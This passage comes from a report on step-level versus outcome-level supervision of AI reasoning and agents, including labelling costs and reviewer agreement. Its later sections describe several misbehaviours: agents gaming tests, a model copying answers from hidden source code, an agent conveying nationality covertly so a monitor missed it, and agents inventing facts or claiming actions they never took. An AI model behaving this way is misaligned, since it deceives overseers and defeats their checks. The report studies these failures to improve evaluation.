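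The argument has exceptions. A reviewer can sometimes reject a result without finding the mistake, for example by putting the proposed value of x back into the equation. In the refund example, anyone who opens the customer's account can see, without reading any messages, that run D returned $240 instead of $480. A reviewer may also notice an absurd statement near the end of a solution and then have to go back to find the first mistake. So the two kinds of checking are closest in effort when the product is the reasoning itself, as in a proof.

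A second reason to stop at the first error is that the labels after it have no clear meaning. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, follow the same rule because they find it difficult to define whether a later step is correct. In the greatest-common-factor solution, for example, the model wrongly factorises 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴, then correctly factorises 20!, correctly takes the lowest power of each shared prime, and arrives at 320,000. The last line follows from the earlier ones but is false.

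PRM800K's labellers had the final answers, so the project did not really test labelling without an answer key. A labeller who knows that the final answer is wrong will keep looking until they find the mistake, but one who doesn't know might read a convincing solution to the end and approve it. Labelling may therefore take more hours than the table shows, and produce worse labels, when there is no answer key.

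### Similar answers, fewer wrong steps

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K to test what process-based training gains over training on final answers alone. They measured two error rates. The first is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. The second, which they call trace error, is the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. If the gold judgement requires every step to be right, trace error is h from the first section, the share of passes that are hidden failures.

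One of their models learned only from final answers. It started with five worked examples in its prompt, then trained repeatedly on its own solutions that reached the correct final answer. Another learned to imitate human-written solutions to GSM8K problems. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote on the final answer or a reward model helped choose one.

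| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answer | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The model trained on answers alone got nearly as many final answers right as the one that imitated people, and it needed only one to four tokens of human-supplied text per question instead of hundreds. But with majority voting, almost one in five of its correct answers came from solutions with a faulty step. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model calculates that he uses six masks a day, then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and still reaches the correct total of 12 for two days.

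Most of this improvement came from imitating human solutions, not from labelling steps. The 9,856 step labels, on 1,560 solutions, affect only the last row. Compared with the ORM, the PRM lowered final-answer error from 14.8% to 14.1% and trace error from 4.4% to 3.5%. Trace error ranged from 0.6% to 8.3% with the ORM and from 0.5% to 6.5% with the PRM, depending on whether both raters or only one had to object to a step. The 0.9-point difference in trace error is well within that uncertainty. The PRM also started from the ORM's parameters, because there were too few labels to train it from scratch.

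Although the ORM had never seen a step label, its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. Training the answers-only model against an ORM, instead of directly against final answers, cut its trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

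They warn against expecting this elsewhere. In mathematics, bad steps usually spoil the answer, so a model that learns to predict right answers will tend to learn to recognize good steps. But when the refund agent skips the identity check, the expected database is no less likely, so training an ORM on database comparisons wouldn't teach it to mark down the omission.

The human verdicts were also least reliable where they mattered most, on solutions with correct final answers. When annotators looked for the first mistake in the training solutions, two of them agreed 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). For the solutions with correct final answers, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning was sound, but kappa was only 0.34. Most of these solutions had sound reasoning, so two people would have agreed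 about 80% of the time by chance. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer often has one clear mistake, whereas a bad step behind a right answer can be subtle. They also printed five randomly chosen trace errors and disagreed with one, in which the annotator had objected to a blank line.

Only 13.2% of the solutions in PRM800K's second phase ended in a correct answer. The project was very good at collecting mistakes in failed solutions, but it collected far fewer examples of the difficult case, where wrong reasoning leads to a right answer and an answer check can't detect the failure.

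### What 800,000 labels bought

For PRM800K, OpenAI had 48 times as many labelled solutions as DeepMind, harder problems and a stronger model. Lightman and colleagues had the model write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems held out of training. The PRM scored each solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that the individual steps were right, and picked the solution with the highest score. Its pick had the correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote, which needs no reward model. Training on step labels therefore yielded correct answers to 29 more of the 500 problems than using the ORM, which needed no human labels.

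The PRM's lead over the ORM widened as the number of candidate solutions grew. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the PRM's picks held steady while the ORM's got slightly worse, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it could wrongly score highly. Gao and colleagues studied the same danger with best-of-n sampling.

Whether neutral steps counted as positive or negative made little difference here. Lightman and colleagues tried both, combining the step scores by either their product or their minimum. All four versions scored between 77.4% and 78.2%.

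The PRM also did better on 234 questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, taken from exams too recent to be in the model's original training data. It chose a correct solution for 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. In calculus, chemistry and physics, the ORM did worse than majority voting.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) called the result a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up for a safer method, but here process supervision, which OpenAI considered safer, also performed better. The announcement limits the claim to mathematics and says it is unknown how far the result generalises.

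All of these scores come from checking final answers. If the PRM picked a solution with the right answer and a nonsensical third line, it got full credit. The 78.2% shows that step labels help a model find right answers, but not how many hidden failures they removed. Lightman and colleagues did not repeat the trace-error measurement from the DeepMind study. They also did not use the PRM to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the labels improved the choice between solutions but not the model's ability to write them.

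### A fairer comparison, with a model as the labeller

The six-point lead over the ORM is hard to interpret because the two reward models differed in more than the kind of label. The ORM was trained on 100 random solutions per problem, roughly ten times as many solutions as the PRM, whose solutions were chosen for being convincing but wrong. The researchers couldn't simply train the ORM on the PRM's solutions, since nearly all of them would have been labelled "incorrect". The ORM's answer checker also marked some solutions with bad reasoning as correct, and it isn't obvious whether that is a problem with outcome supervision in general or with this particular checker.

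To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM took the place of human labellers. They used models pretrained with about 200 times less computing power and sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. Each set of solutions then got three kinds of labels:

- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first step that it considered wrong
- one label per solution from the large PRM, which was positive only if it found no wrong step
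- one label per solution from the final-answer check.

Reward models trained on the step labels chose correct answers most often, regardless of the number of solutions. Models trained on the large PRM's whole-solution labels came second, and those trained on final-answer checks came last.

The order is informative because each comparison changes one thing. The final-answer check and the PRM's whole-solution label both give a single verdict, but the PRM can reject a right answer with wrong reasoning. The improvement from the first to the second therefore comes mostly from a sounder verdict. The step labels come from the same PRM and agree with its verdict on every solution. They add only the position of the first error, which also helped. Lightman and colleagues explain that a model told only that a long solution is wrong has to work out where the error is, and that on hard problems, where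 most solutions contain an error, the label "incorrect" provides very little information.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" treats the PRM's whole-solution label as the more relevant baseline, on the view that MATH exaggerates the problem of right answers with wrong reasoning. For agents, labels from the final-result checker seem a more sensible baseline. Cao and colleagues found many corrupt passes on τ-bench, so a realistic comparison should include the checker's mistakes.

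One weakness of the experiment is that the labeller was a model. Its labels were free of mistakes caused by fatigue, but any error it made went into the training data. Lightman and colleagues print a few incorrect solutions that the large PRM scored as correct. In one, about two people exchanging coloured balls, the PRM accepted a step that counted five favourable cases instead of ten, which halved the probability. A second weakness is that the comparison again measured success by final answers.

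The experiment helps reconcile the two studies. According to Lightman and colleagues, a small number of step labels and a large number of outcome labels lead to similar results, which is what Uesato and colleagues found with 1,560 labelled solutions. Step labels show an advantage as their number grows. This is discouraging for a developer with a small budget, because outcome labels are free and the first thousand or so step-labelled solutions may not give better results.

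### Choosing which solutions to label

Selecting which solutions to label can make better use of reviewers' time. In the same small-scale setting, Lightman and colleagues trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and had it score another 1,000 for each. Of the solutions they then selected for labelling, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. They estimated that labelling this selection was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions at random.

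The figure of 2.6 comes from comparing the slopes of two fitted lines, and the largest selected set fell slightly below its line. The researchers think taking 200 of 1,000 solutions left too little variety. They also tried retraining the selecting model as labels came in, as they had done between the ten rounds of PRM800K, but the process became unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the resulting models were no better. So the 2.6 doesn't measure what selection saved in PRM800K itself. Human labels were too expensive for them to collect a second, random set for comparison.

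This kind of selection needs an outcome check to identify the wrong solutions before anyone reads them. Duan and colleagues use a rule that doesn't need one. Their PRM makes several predictions for each step, and a solution is labelled only if the predictions disagree or fall near the midpoint between correct and incorrect at any step up to the first predicted error. On 100,000 solutions, this matched the results of full labelling while using half the labels. Random selection with the same number of labels scored 3.3% lower. The labeller was again a model, QwQ-32B, so the saving was in computing. If the saving is similar with human labellers, the rule would be useful for agent runs, where a convincing failure may have passed every automatic check.

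Two years after PRM800K, Duan and colleagues report results on ProcessBench, a test in which a reward model has to find the first wrong step in a solution. The PRM800K approach scored 57.5% and their own scored 75.0%. They started with more than a million solutions, kept the uncertain ones and had a model label them. The underlying models and the solutions also differ, so the gap doesn't show that a model labels steps better than people do. But human labelling at PRM800K's scale has become hard to justify for mathematics, where *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reports over 1.5 million step labels made without any human annotation.

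### A theorem in favour of outcomes

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes doesn't need vastly more data than learning from step labels, even though step labels seem to carry more information than a single score at the end.

Suppose that a developer has n recorded runs of H steps each, and knows only the total score of each run. The developer looks for a function that assigns a reward to every step, and chooses the one whose sums over whole runs come closest to the recorded totals. Let π be a policy, meaning a way of choosing actions, which may differ from the one that produced the recordings. Let J(π) be the true average score that π would earn, and Ĵ(π) the average that the fitted function predicts. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

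|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. C, a measure of coverage, is the largest ratio of how often π takes an action in a given situation to how often the recorded policy did.

Jia and colleagues show that the fitted function's errors can cancel out only to a limited extent in situations that the recordings visit often. Cancellation matters because if the function overrates one step and underrates another, the totals can look right while a new policy takes the overrated step again and again. But many different beginnings lead to each of these situations, and many different endings follow. If the function made large and varied errors on the beginnings, they would cancel only with matching errors on the endings. Most combinations wouldn't match, so the totals would visibly disagree with the recorded scores.

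Once the developer has rewards for individual steps, any learning method designed for step labels can use them. The total data needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of steps, H, whereas researchers had feared exponential growth. Jia and colleagues conclude that if step supervision does better in practice, the likely cause is the learning algorithms, not a shortage of information in the outcomes.

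Polynomial growth can still require many runs. To keep the error bound constant, n has to grow with the cube of H, so going from 10 steps to 25 multiplies the required number of runs by almost 16. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real problems may need far fewer. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks for the minimum number of runs needed. It uses a game in which one of two actions is slightly better at every step, and the learner sees only a final label of either 0 or H whose average equals the true total. If the better action earns 0.2 more and there are 10 steps, the learner has to detect a difference of 0.2 in the average of a label that is always 0 or 10. By a rough calculation, that takes on the order of (10/0.2)², or 2,500, runs. A learner that could see the reward for each step would need to try each action only once.

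The theorem also assumes that the recordings already exist. An agent that learns by exploring has to decide what to try next, and for that case *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a fundamental separation between outcome feedback and feedback on every step.

Coverage is a more serious problem for language models. The proof relies on different runs passing through the same situations, and each situation must contain everything that matters for what comes next. For a model that writes text, the situation is usually the whole text so far, so two long runs almost never pass through the same one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes a ratio between the probabilities of whole trajectories, which can grow exponentially. If a newly trained agent is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 10 choices, the ratio for the whole run is 1,024. With 25 choices,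 it is over 33 million. The result is much more useful in robotics, where the position of an arm may be all that matters.

The true reward function must also be among the candidates, and the recorded outcome must be the sum of the true rewards for the steps. The second assumption excludes hidden failures. In the refund example, run A verifies the customer's identity and run B doesn't, so B's true total must be lower, but the database comparison gives both runs the same score. A function fitted to those scores will give the identity check no value, and more runs will only reinforce that error. The theorem shows that a correct score for a whole run can often replace separate scores for its steps, but it doesn't show that the score from the database comparison is correct.

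A developer could meet the assumption by having an expert read every run and give the gold verdict, with the whole penalty applied to the first serious fault. But an expert who has read enough of run B to fail it has already found the missing identity check, and could take a few seconds to note the step where it occurred.

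## Reviewing agent trajectories by hand: hours, prices and agreement

The expert who fails run B for its missing identity check reads a conversation of perhaps 25 turns. Many agent runs are several times longer, and a reviewer often can't judge a step just by reading it. The cost of PRM800K, where a solution took about 11 ratings, is therefore a poor guide to the cost of reviewing agents.

### Why agent steps take longer to judge

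Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected 1,140 failed agent runs on tasks such as writing software, planning trips and using websites. The runs averaged 156 steps.

A single step can also contain a lot of text. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), people labeled agent runs on SWE-bench problems and on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research. The GAIA runs averaged only about eight steps, but their raw logs averaged 287,000 tokens. Reading such a log in full would take about 14 hours, at three words for every four tokens and 250 words a minute, but annotators spent 30 minutes on one. Much of a raw log is formatting and technical data that a reviewer can ignore, but it also contains what the agent's tools returned, and the reviewer may have to search through a lot of it to find the sentence that the agent misread.

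The evidence needed to check a tool call may lie outside the trajectory, whereas a reviewer can check a line of a proof against the lines above it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, describe agents that searched the web for a fact and didn't find it. Annotators had to go through the browser history and visit each page themselves to find out whether the fact was missing from the site or the agent had overlooked it. Deshpande and colleagues didn't check anything outside the trajectory, and note that doing so would have taken longer.

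Because agents can repair their own mistakes, *LongRCA Bench* labels the earliest step that introduced a decisive error still unrepaired at the end of the run. An annotator who finds a wrong step therefore has to keep reading to see whether the agent fixed it. In half of the runs, at least 48 steps followed the decisive error, and in 28% more than 100 did. PRM800K's labellers didn't have to read on, because they stopped at the first wrong line.

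Other steps achieve nothing and do no harm. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, count an inefficient, exploratory or unsuccessful action as aligned with the user's wishes if it was a genuine attempt to advance the task. The rule is sensible, but annotators must judge the purpose of an action, which is harder than checking a calculation.

Two reviewers can find the same omission but mark different steps, because an omission has no step of its own. In run B, one reviewer might mark the refund call, because that is where the agent broke the policy. Another might mark the earlier message in which the agent moved on to the cancellation without verifying the customer.

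There is no agreed size for a step. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, complain that text-labelling tools have no way to represent a tool call or one agent delegating to another, which leaves the smallest unit unclear. Their software turns a log into a nested list of steps. In one trip from *LongRCA Bench*, an agent saved several places to stay in a single output, which the log divides into steps 73 to 77. Each time, it mistook the price per night for the price of the two-night stay. A reviewer could count that as one error or five. The benchmark lists step 73 as the answer, although the place the agent finally chose came from step 74.

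For the same reason, the price per step is not very useful for comparing projects, and the cost of a whole trajectory works better. In *TRAIL*, a step is one call to a model or a tool, and the first reading took about 3.6 minutes per step for GAIA but 1.2 minutes for SWE-bench.

### What three projects spent

Deshpande and colleagues asked their annotators for the most detail. The four annotators, who had experience in software engineering and debugging logs, went through every model call and tool call in order. For each error, they recorded the category, evidence, a description and the severity. They then rated the whole trajectory from 1 to 5 on reliability, security, planning and instruction following. They marked 841 errors across 148 trajectories, an average of almost six each.

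Labelling took 30 minutes for a GAIA run and 40 for a SWE-bench run. Machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds of 20 minutes, which added 80 minutes and brought the totals to 110 and 120. Ma and colleagues, who compare the labelling costs of several benchmarks, use the midpoint of 115 minutes and an assumed wage of $20 an hour to estimate a cost of $38 per trajectory.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues asked experts to diagnose each failure rather than list every error. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs in which several agents worked together. For each run, an expert named the agent most responsible for the failure, the step where it made the decisive error, and the reason. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and if there are several, the earliest counts. Nobody can observe the corrected run, so the expert has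 to imagine how the other agents would have continued.

The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this, or 84.3 hours in all. That comes to 27.5 minutes per run, or $9.20 at $20 an hour. They divided the runs equally among themselves, marked between 15% and 30% of their own annotations as uncertain, and discussed those until everyone agreed. Each then went through another's work. Ma and colleagues give the correct price but wrongly say that all three experts labelled every run and that the 27.5 minutes is the time per annotator. At that rate, each run would cost $27.50.

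The figure may also be low for agents in general. The researchers used only 30 GAIA questions for one of their systems, Magentic-One, because its logs were long and complex to annotate.

In the third project, *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,128 runs of up to 100 steps by agents that operated websites, phones and desktop computers. Three annotators independently reviewed every screenshot, action and piece of written reasoning, then passed or failed the run as a whole and wrote down why. They also rated passed runs on efficiency and on how well the actions matched the request, and tagged failed runs with the kinds of error responsible. They did not label individual steps. When the three disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the run together and decided.

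The labelling, the senior reviews and a later re-examination of 373 difficult runs took about 800 hours. That averages about 43 minutes for each run labelled, or 47 minutes for each of the 1,019 runs left after the reviewers discarded 109 for quality problems.

| Project | What annotators decided | Who looked at each run | Person-minutes per run | Cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | Every error, with its step, type and seriousness, and four ratings of the run | One annotator, then four rounds of checks | 110–120 | $37–$40 |
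| Sun and colleagues | Pass or fail with a reason, then ratings or error tags | Three annotators, and two senior reviewers if they disagreed | 43 | $14 |
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | The agent responsible, the decisive step and the reason | One expert, then a check by another and discussion of doubtful cases | 27.5 | $9 |

The total is higher for a pass-or-fail verdict than for a diagnosis, but only because Sun and colleagues had every run read three times. A single reading took them at most 14 minutes, a figure that assumes the senior reviews took no time. The first reading in *TRAIL* took 30 to 40 minutes. A verdict on the whole run therefore seems to take less than half as long as a search for every error. This ratio is only rough because the runs differ so much, and looking through screenshots is different work from reading program output.

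### How often reviewers disagree

If two careful reviewers disagree, a developer has to pay for more reviews or accept labels that depend on who made them. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely.

*LongRCA Bench* had 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science label agent runs, using model-written summaries to help them navigate the logs. At least two students labelled each of 294 runs, which gave 310 pairs of answers. The two students in a pair chose the same step 40.3% of the time. They were within five steps of each other 50.3% of the time and more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. They named the same agent role as responsible in 66.1% of pairs.

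Allowing a margin of five steps raises agreement by only ten points, so disputes over where a step begins, such as the one over the five places to stay, explain little of the disagreement. More often, the annotators seem to have blamed different events.

These figures also put a rough limit on how accurate one annotator can be. Suppose each run has one right answer and an annotator finds it with probability a. Two annotators working independently then both find it with probability a². They may sometimes agree on a wrong answer too, so a² can't be more than the agreement rate of 0.403, and a can't be more than about 0.63. An annotator working alone would therefore name the wrong step in over a third of the runs. The researchers had two experts settle the disagreements and re-examined every run they kept. They dropped 60 of the 1,200 runs as ambiguous or badly supported.

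At the other extreme, Ning and colleagues had three annotators label 2,264 single actions by agents operating a computer. The annotators marked each action as aligned with the user's request or as misaligned in one of three ways: the agent obeyed malicious instructions planted in its environment (in a web page, for example), caused harm by mistake, or did something irrelevant. The annotators' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.84.

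If p_o is the share of cases on which annotators agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, with each handing out the same mix of labels at random, then kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Huang and colleagues had two models label the same runs. The models agreed 91% of the time with a kappa of 0.82, which implies 50% agreement by chance. In the DeepMind study of mathematics solutions, 87% agreement gave a kappa of only 0.34 because chance agreement was much higher. Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to more than two annotators by averaging over pairs. In the data from Ning and colleagues, 56% of the actions were aligned, and the three kinds of misalignment made up 25%, 9% and 10%. Chance agreement would be about 39%, so a kappa of 0.84 corresponds to agreement on roughly 90% of actions.

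Chance doesn't explain why the students' agreement was so much lower. Two people choosing at random among 156 steps would almost never pick the same one, so correcting for chance would turn the students' 40.3% agreement into a kappa of about 0.40.

Much of the difference comes from what the annotators are asked. Suppose that two annotators review a long run in order and agree on 99% of the steps, with their disagreements falling at random. If asked about single steps, they would look almost unanimous. But the probability that they reach step 100 without disagreeing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so if they were asked for the first serious error and it was at step 100, they would usually give different answers. This is only an illustration, because real annotators weigh errors against each other with the whole run in view, but it shows how small differences in judgement add up over a long run.

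The actions that Ning and colleagues chose were also easier to judge. To get enough misaligned actions, they kept runs in which a planted attack had succeeded, and they inserted deviations, such as deleting a file, into ordinary runs. An experienced annotator first removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty part of the screen, which left about four actions per run.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests the question's effect more directly, because the same reviewers answered an easy and a hard question about the same runs. Five reviewers audited all 1,000 of its simulated runs, which were generated with labels already attached. The reviewers changed only five verdicts on whether a run was safe. But they changed 165 of the more detailed labels, which give the source of the risk, the kind of failure and the resulting harm. These changes affected 129 of the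 497 unsafe runs, or 26%.

An audit like this understates disagreement, since people who see an existing label tend to leave it alone. The generator had also made each run to be either safe or unsafe, so the safe-or-unsafe label was likely to be right before anyone reviewed it. Deshpande and colleagues infer high agreement between annotators from a similar exercise, in which reviewers changed the labels on 5.3% of GAIA steps and 5.6% of SWE-bench steps. But 71% of the steps in their dataset contained no error, so a low overall rate of changes is compatible with considerable disagreement about the rest.

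Reviewers can also disagree when the question is simple. The annotators in *OSReward* only had to pass or fail each run, yet they split on a quarter of the runs. Pairs of annotators agreed 83.3% of the time. Sun and colleagues report a "calibrated" value of 0.797 for Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic much like kappa. With two possible verdicts, chance agreement is at least 50%, so the ordinary formula gives no more than 0.67. Some failed runs looked just like completed tasks, and some successful ones took a convoluted route. When reviewers rechecked 373 of the difficult runs, they found 18 with the wrong verdict.

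Reviewers can agree even on a hard question. In *CodeTracer* (2026), reviewers who independently looked for the critical error in a run reached a kappa of 0.73 on a random 15% of the trajectories. They were the paper's own authors, so they knew exactly what counted as a critical error. They also had the reference solution and could run the agent's environment to settle doubtful cases. Each reviewer labelled all the attempts at a given task, by 15 combinations of model and agent software, and so got to know the task well. The students working on LongRCA Bench had the task, the log and the result of the automatic evaluation. A developer who wants reliable step labels may do better to give reviewers a reference solution and a working environment than to hire more reviewers.

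### The price of reviewing 1,000 trajectories

We can roughly budget for reviewing 1,000 trajectories at either 30 minutes each, for a single reading, or 115 minutes each, as in *TRAIL* with its four rounds of checks. For comparison, we assume that a developer could write an outcome check for the same runs in ten hours.

The table uses both an assumed rate of $20 an hour and a rate that a project actually paid. Deshpande and colleagues paid annotators chosen for their knowledge of computer science $12.66 per trajectory. Each trajectory took 30 to 40 minutes, so they paid between $19 and $25.32 an hour, and the table uses the higher figure.

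| Work | Hours | At $20 an hour | At $25.32 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 30-minute reading of each run | 500 | $10,000 | $12,700 |
| 115 minutes of labelling and checks per run | 1,917 | $38,300 | $48,500 |
| Writing one outcome check | 10 | $200 | $250 |

The two wages are so close that the cost depends far more on the amount of checking than on which wage is used. Both are probably too low for people reviewing agents that do specialised work. At an assumed $100 an hour for a lawyer or a senior engineer, the two kinds of review would cost $50,000 and $192,000, and the check would cost $1,000.

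The first row assumes one opinion per run. If two people read each run for m minutes, and a third reads it for as long whenever they disagree, the average time per run is (2 + d)·m, where d is the share of runs on which the first two disagree. With 30-minute readings and the pass-or-fail disagreement rate found in OSReward (d = 0.167), the 1,000 runs take 1,083 hours. With the disagreement rate found in LongRCA Bench (d = 0.597), they take 1,298 hours. Most of the extra time goes to the second reading, which is needed on every run to find the disagreements. *CodeTracer* labelled only 15% of its runs twice, which here would add 75 hours. That is enough to measure how reliable the labels are, but it doesn't correct the mistakes in the other 85%.

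The outcome check seems to take almost no labour because the table assumes that one check covers all 1,000 runs. Writing a check takes ten hours, as long as 20 of the shorter reviews or about five of the longer ones, so a check for a single task saves labour only if the agent attempts that task more times than that. If the 1,000 runs are 50 attempts at each of 20 tasks, writing 20 checks takes 200 hours, far less than either kind of review. With ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, the checks take 1,000 hours, twice as long as reading every run once. If every run is a different customer's request, writing a check for each would take 10,000 hours, and the developer can save labour only with rules that apply to every request, such as searching the log for an identity check before a refund.

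## What step review catches, and what it still misses

Reading 1,000 trajectories takes hundreds of hours. The developer learns things about each run that the result doesn't show, but even a careful reader will miss some failures.

### Failures that only the trajectory shows

Runs B and C of the refund example both leave the database in the correct state. A reviewer who reads the conversations alongside the policy can see that the agent issued the refund without an identity check in run B and misstated the rule on economy tickets in run C.

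Cao and colleagues describe this kind of review as comparing parts of the record. Checking the agent's actions against the policy catches run B, and checking its statements against the policy catches run C. Comparing its statements with what the tools returned reveals invented facts, such as the prices, flight details and confirmation numbers that Mistral-Large-3 made up. Comparing its claims with its tool calls reveals actions that never happened. For example, GPT-5 repeatedly promised to act once the customer confirmed, but never made the tool call. Mismatches between claims and actions made up 19% of GPT-5's violations in the airline runs that had passed, but only 2% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's.

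The trajectory can also show how an agent passed a test, as when GPT-5.6 Sol took the expected answer from hidden source code. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes a milder shortcut on science benchmarks, in which a model guesses an answer and then checks it instead of deriving it. The paper conjectures, but does not test, that training on final answers encourages this because guessing, unlike giving up, may earn a reward. Guessing and checking is a good way to solve some equations, so whether such a run should fail depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure.

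Other faults can leave no trace in the final database. Suppose the refund agent cancels a stranger's booking by mistake, notices, and restores it. The database ends up correct, but the stranger may have received a cancellation email, and for a few minutes someone else could have bought her seat. Or suppose a customer has two reservations and the agent picks one without asking which she means. It will be right about half the time, and in those runs only the conversation shows that it guessed.

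### Sound steps that add up to a bad run

Each step of run B is fine on its own. The agent finds the reservation, asks why the customer is cancelling, reads back the details, gets a clear yes and issues the refund. The refund is wrong only because the agent skipped a required action earlier. A reviewer with a checklist of required actions will probably notice the omission, but one who judges each step as it comes may approve them all.

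Steps that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this a multi-step reward hack, which they define as an undesired strategy that earns a high reward and needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. In one of their experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming task and then wrote the code. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the task they covered. The code's score depended mainly on the share of those tests it passed.

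With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but very simple tests, then code that passed them without solving the whole problem. It earned a high reward but did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. A reviewer who checked only that the tests were correct and that the code passed them would have approved both steps. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

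Dividing a run into smaller steps makes each one easier to judge, but it also makes faults that span several steps easier to miss. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the largest step that the reviewer can judge accurately. For the refund agent, that might be the whole cancellation, from the customer's request to the refund, instead of each tool call.

Some faults appear only when someone compares many runs. Cao and colleagues warn that agents may demand more verification from some groups of customers than from others. Each conversation might comply with policy, since policies rarely forbid asking for extra proof of identity. A reviewer would have to compare how the agent treats similar customers to find the pattern.

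### Records that leave out the reason

A reviewer can judge only what the software recorded. If the log omits what a tool returned, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent reported it correctly. Gaps can also make good work look bad. If the customer proved her identity in a phone call that the log doesn't include, a correct refund will look like run B.

Even a complete log of messages and actions doesn't show why the agent acted as it did. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect flawed reasoning behind a correct output. They suggest also recording the agent's reasoning, which takes more time and tokens. The record helps only if the written reasoning reflects what drove the action.

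In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent summarised simulated loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made its decisions from the summaries alone. A second model, the monitor, penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that using nationality would improve the agent's score. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the monitor almost never flagged this.

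The researchers confirmed this by changing only the nationality in each application and measuring how far the agent's performance fell. A person reading a single summary would have had little reason to suspect anything. The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have taught the agent to be secretive. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still conveyed nationality covertly. They think the model already tended not to mention it before training.

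In September 2026, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Astra model's reasoning was less monitorable, meaning it was harder to tell from the reasoning what the model was doing.

### Errors that the reviewer doesn't recognise

A complete and accurate record is of little use to a reviewer who can't tell when a step is wrong. In the DeepMind study of mathematics solutions, annotators' agreement about the reasoning behind correct answers was not far above chance, so some must have missed real errors or objected to sound steps. An experienced customer-service supervisor would spot a missing identity check, but might not realise that a database query had also exposed other customers' records.

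The reviewer may also lack context. Cao and colleagues rely on a written policy, and point out that they can't assess violations of the unwritten rules that experts follow. For example, an airline's staff might all know to mention a cheaper way to rebook before cancelling a ticket, although no document requires it.

A second reviewer can catch faults that the first missed through inattention, but not faults that neither knows enough to recognize. If each reviewer overlooks 30% of faults through inattention, and their lapses are independent, both overlook only 9%. But if 30% of faults require knowledge that neither has, the second reviewer finds none of those. The developer would do better to hire someone with the missing knowledge, even for fewer hours.

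Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent's early steps may undermine the evaluation of later ones. For instance, if a reviewer relies on the agent's summary to find the important parts of a long run, a misleading summary can lead them away from the fault.

### Good steps that look wrong

Reviewers can also reject steps that are valid but unfamiliar. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only afterwards that it was brilliant. A panel of experts labelling each move during the game might well have marked it as wrong.

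A game of Go has a definite winner, so the result can show that experts misjudged a move. A strange step is harder to judge when the outcome check is unreliable, because a high score may mean that the step was a good idea nobody had thought of or that it exploited the check.

Learned scorers make similar mistakes. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) compared the step scores from a process reward model with the correctness of the final answers. The two matched reasonably well on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, but on harder problems many solutions with correct answers got low scores. Some of these solutions may have deserved low scores for bad reasoning, but the researchers treat the mismatch as a sign that the scorer is less reliable on hard problems.

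Small error rates add up if one rejected step fails the whole run. Suppose a reviewer wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, and these errors are independent. The chance of at least one false objection is then 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%, in a faultless run of 25 steps, and 79% in a run of 156. A developer can reduce the number of runs failed by mistake by having someone else check each objection first, which takes much less time than reviewing every step twice.

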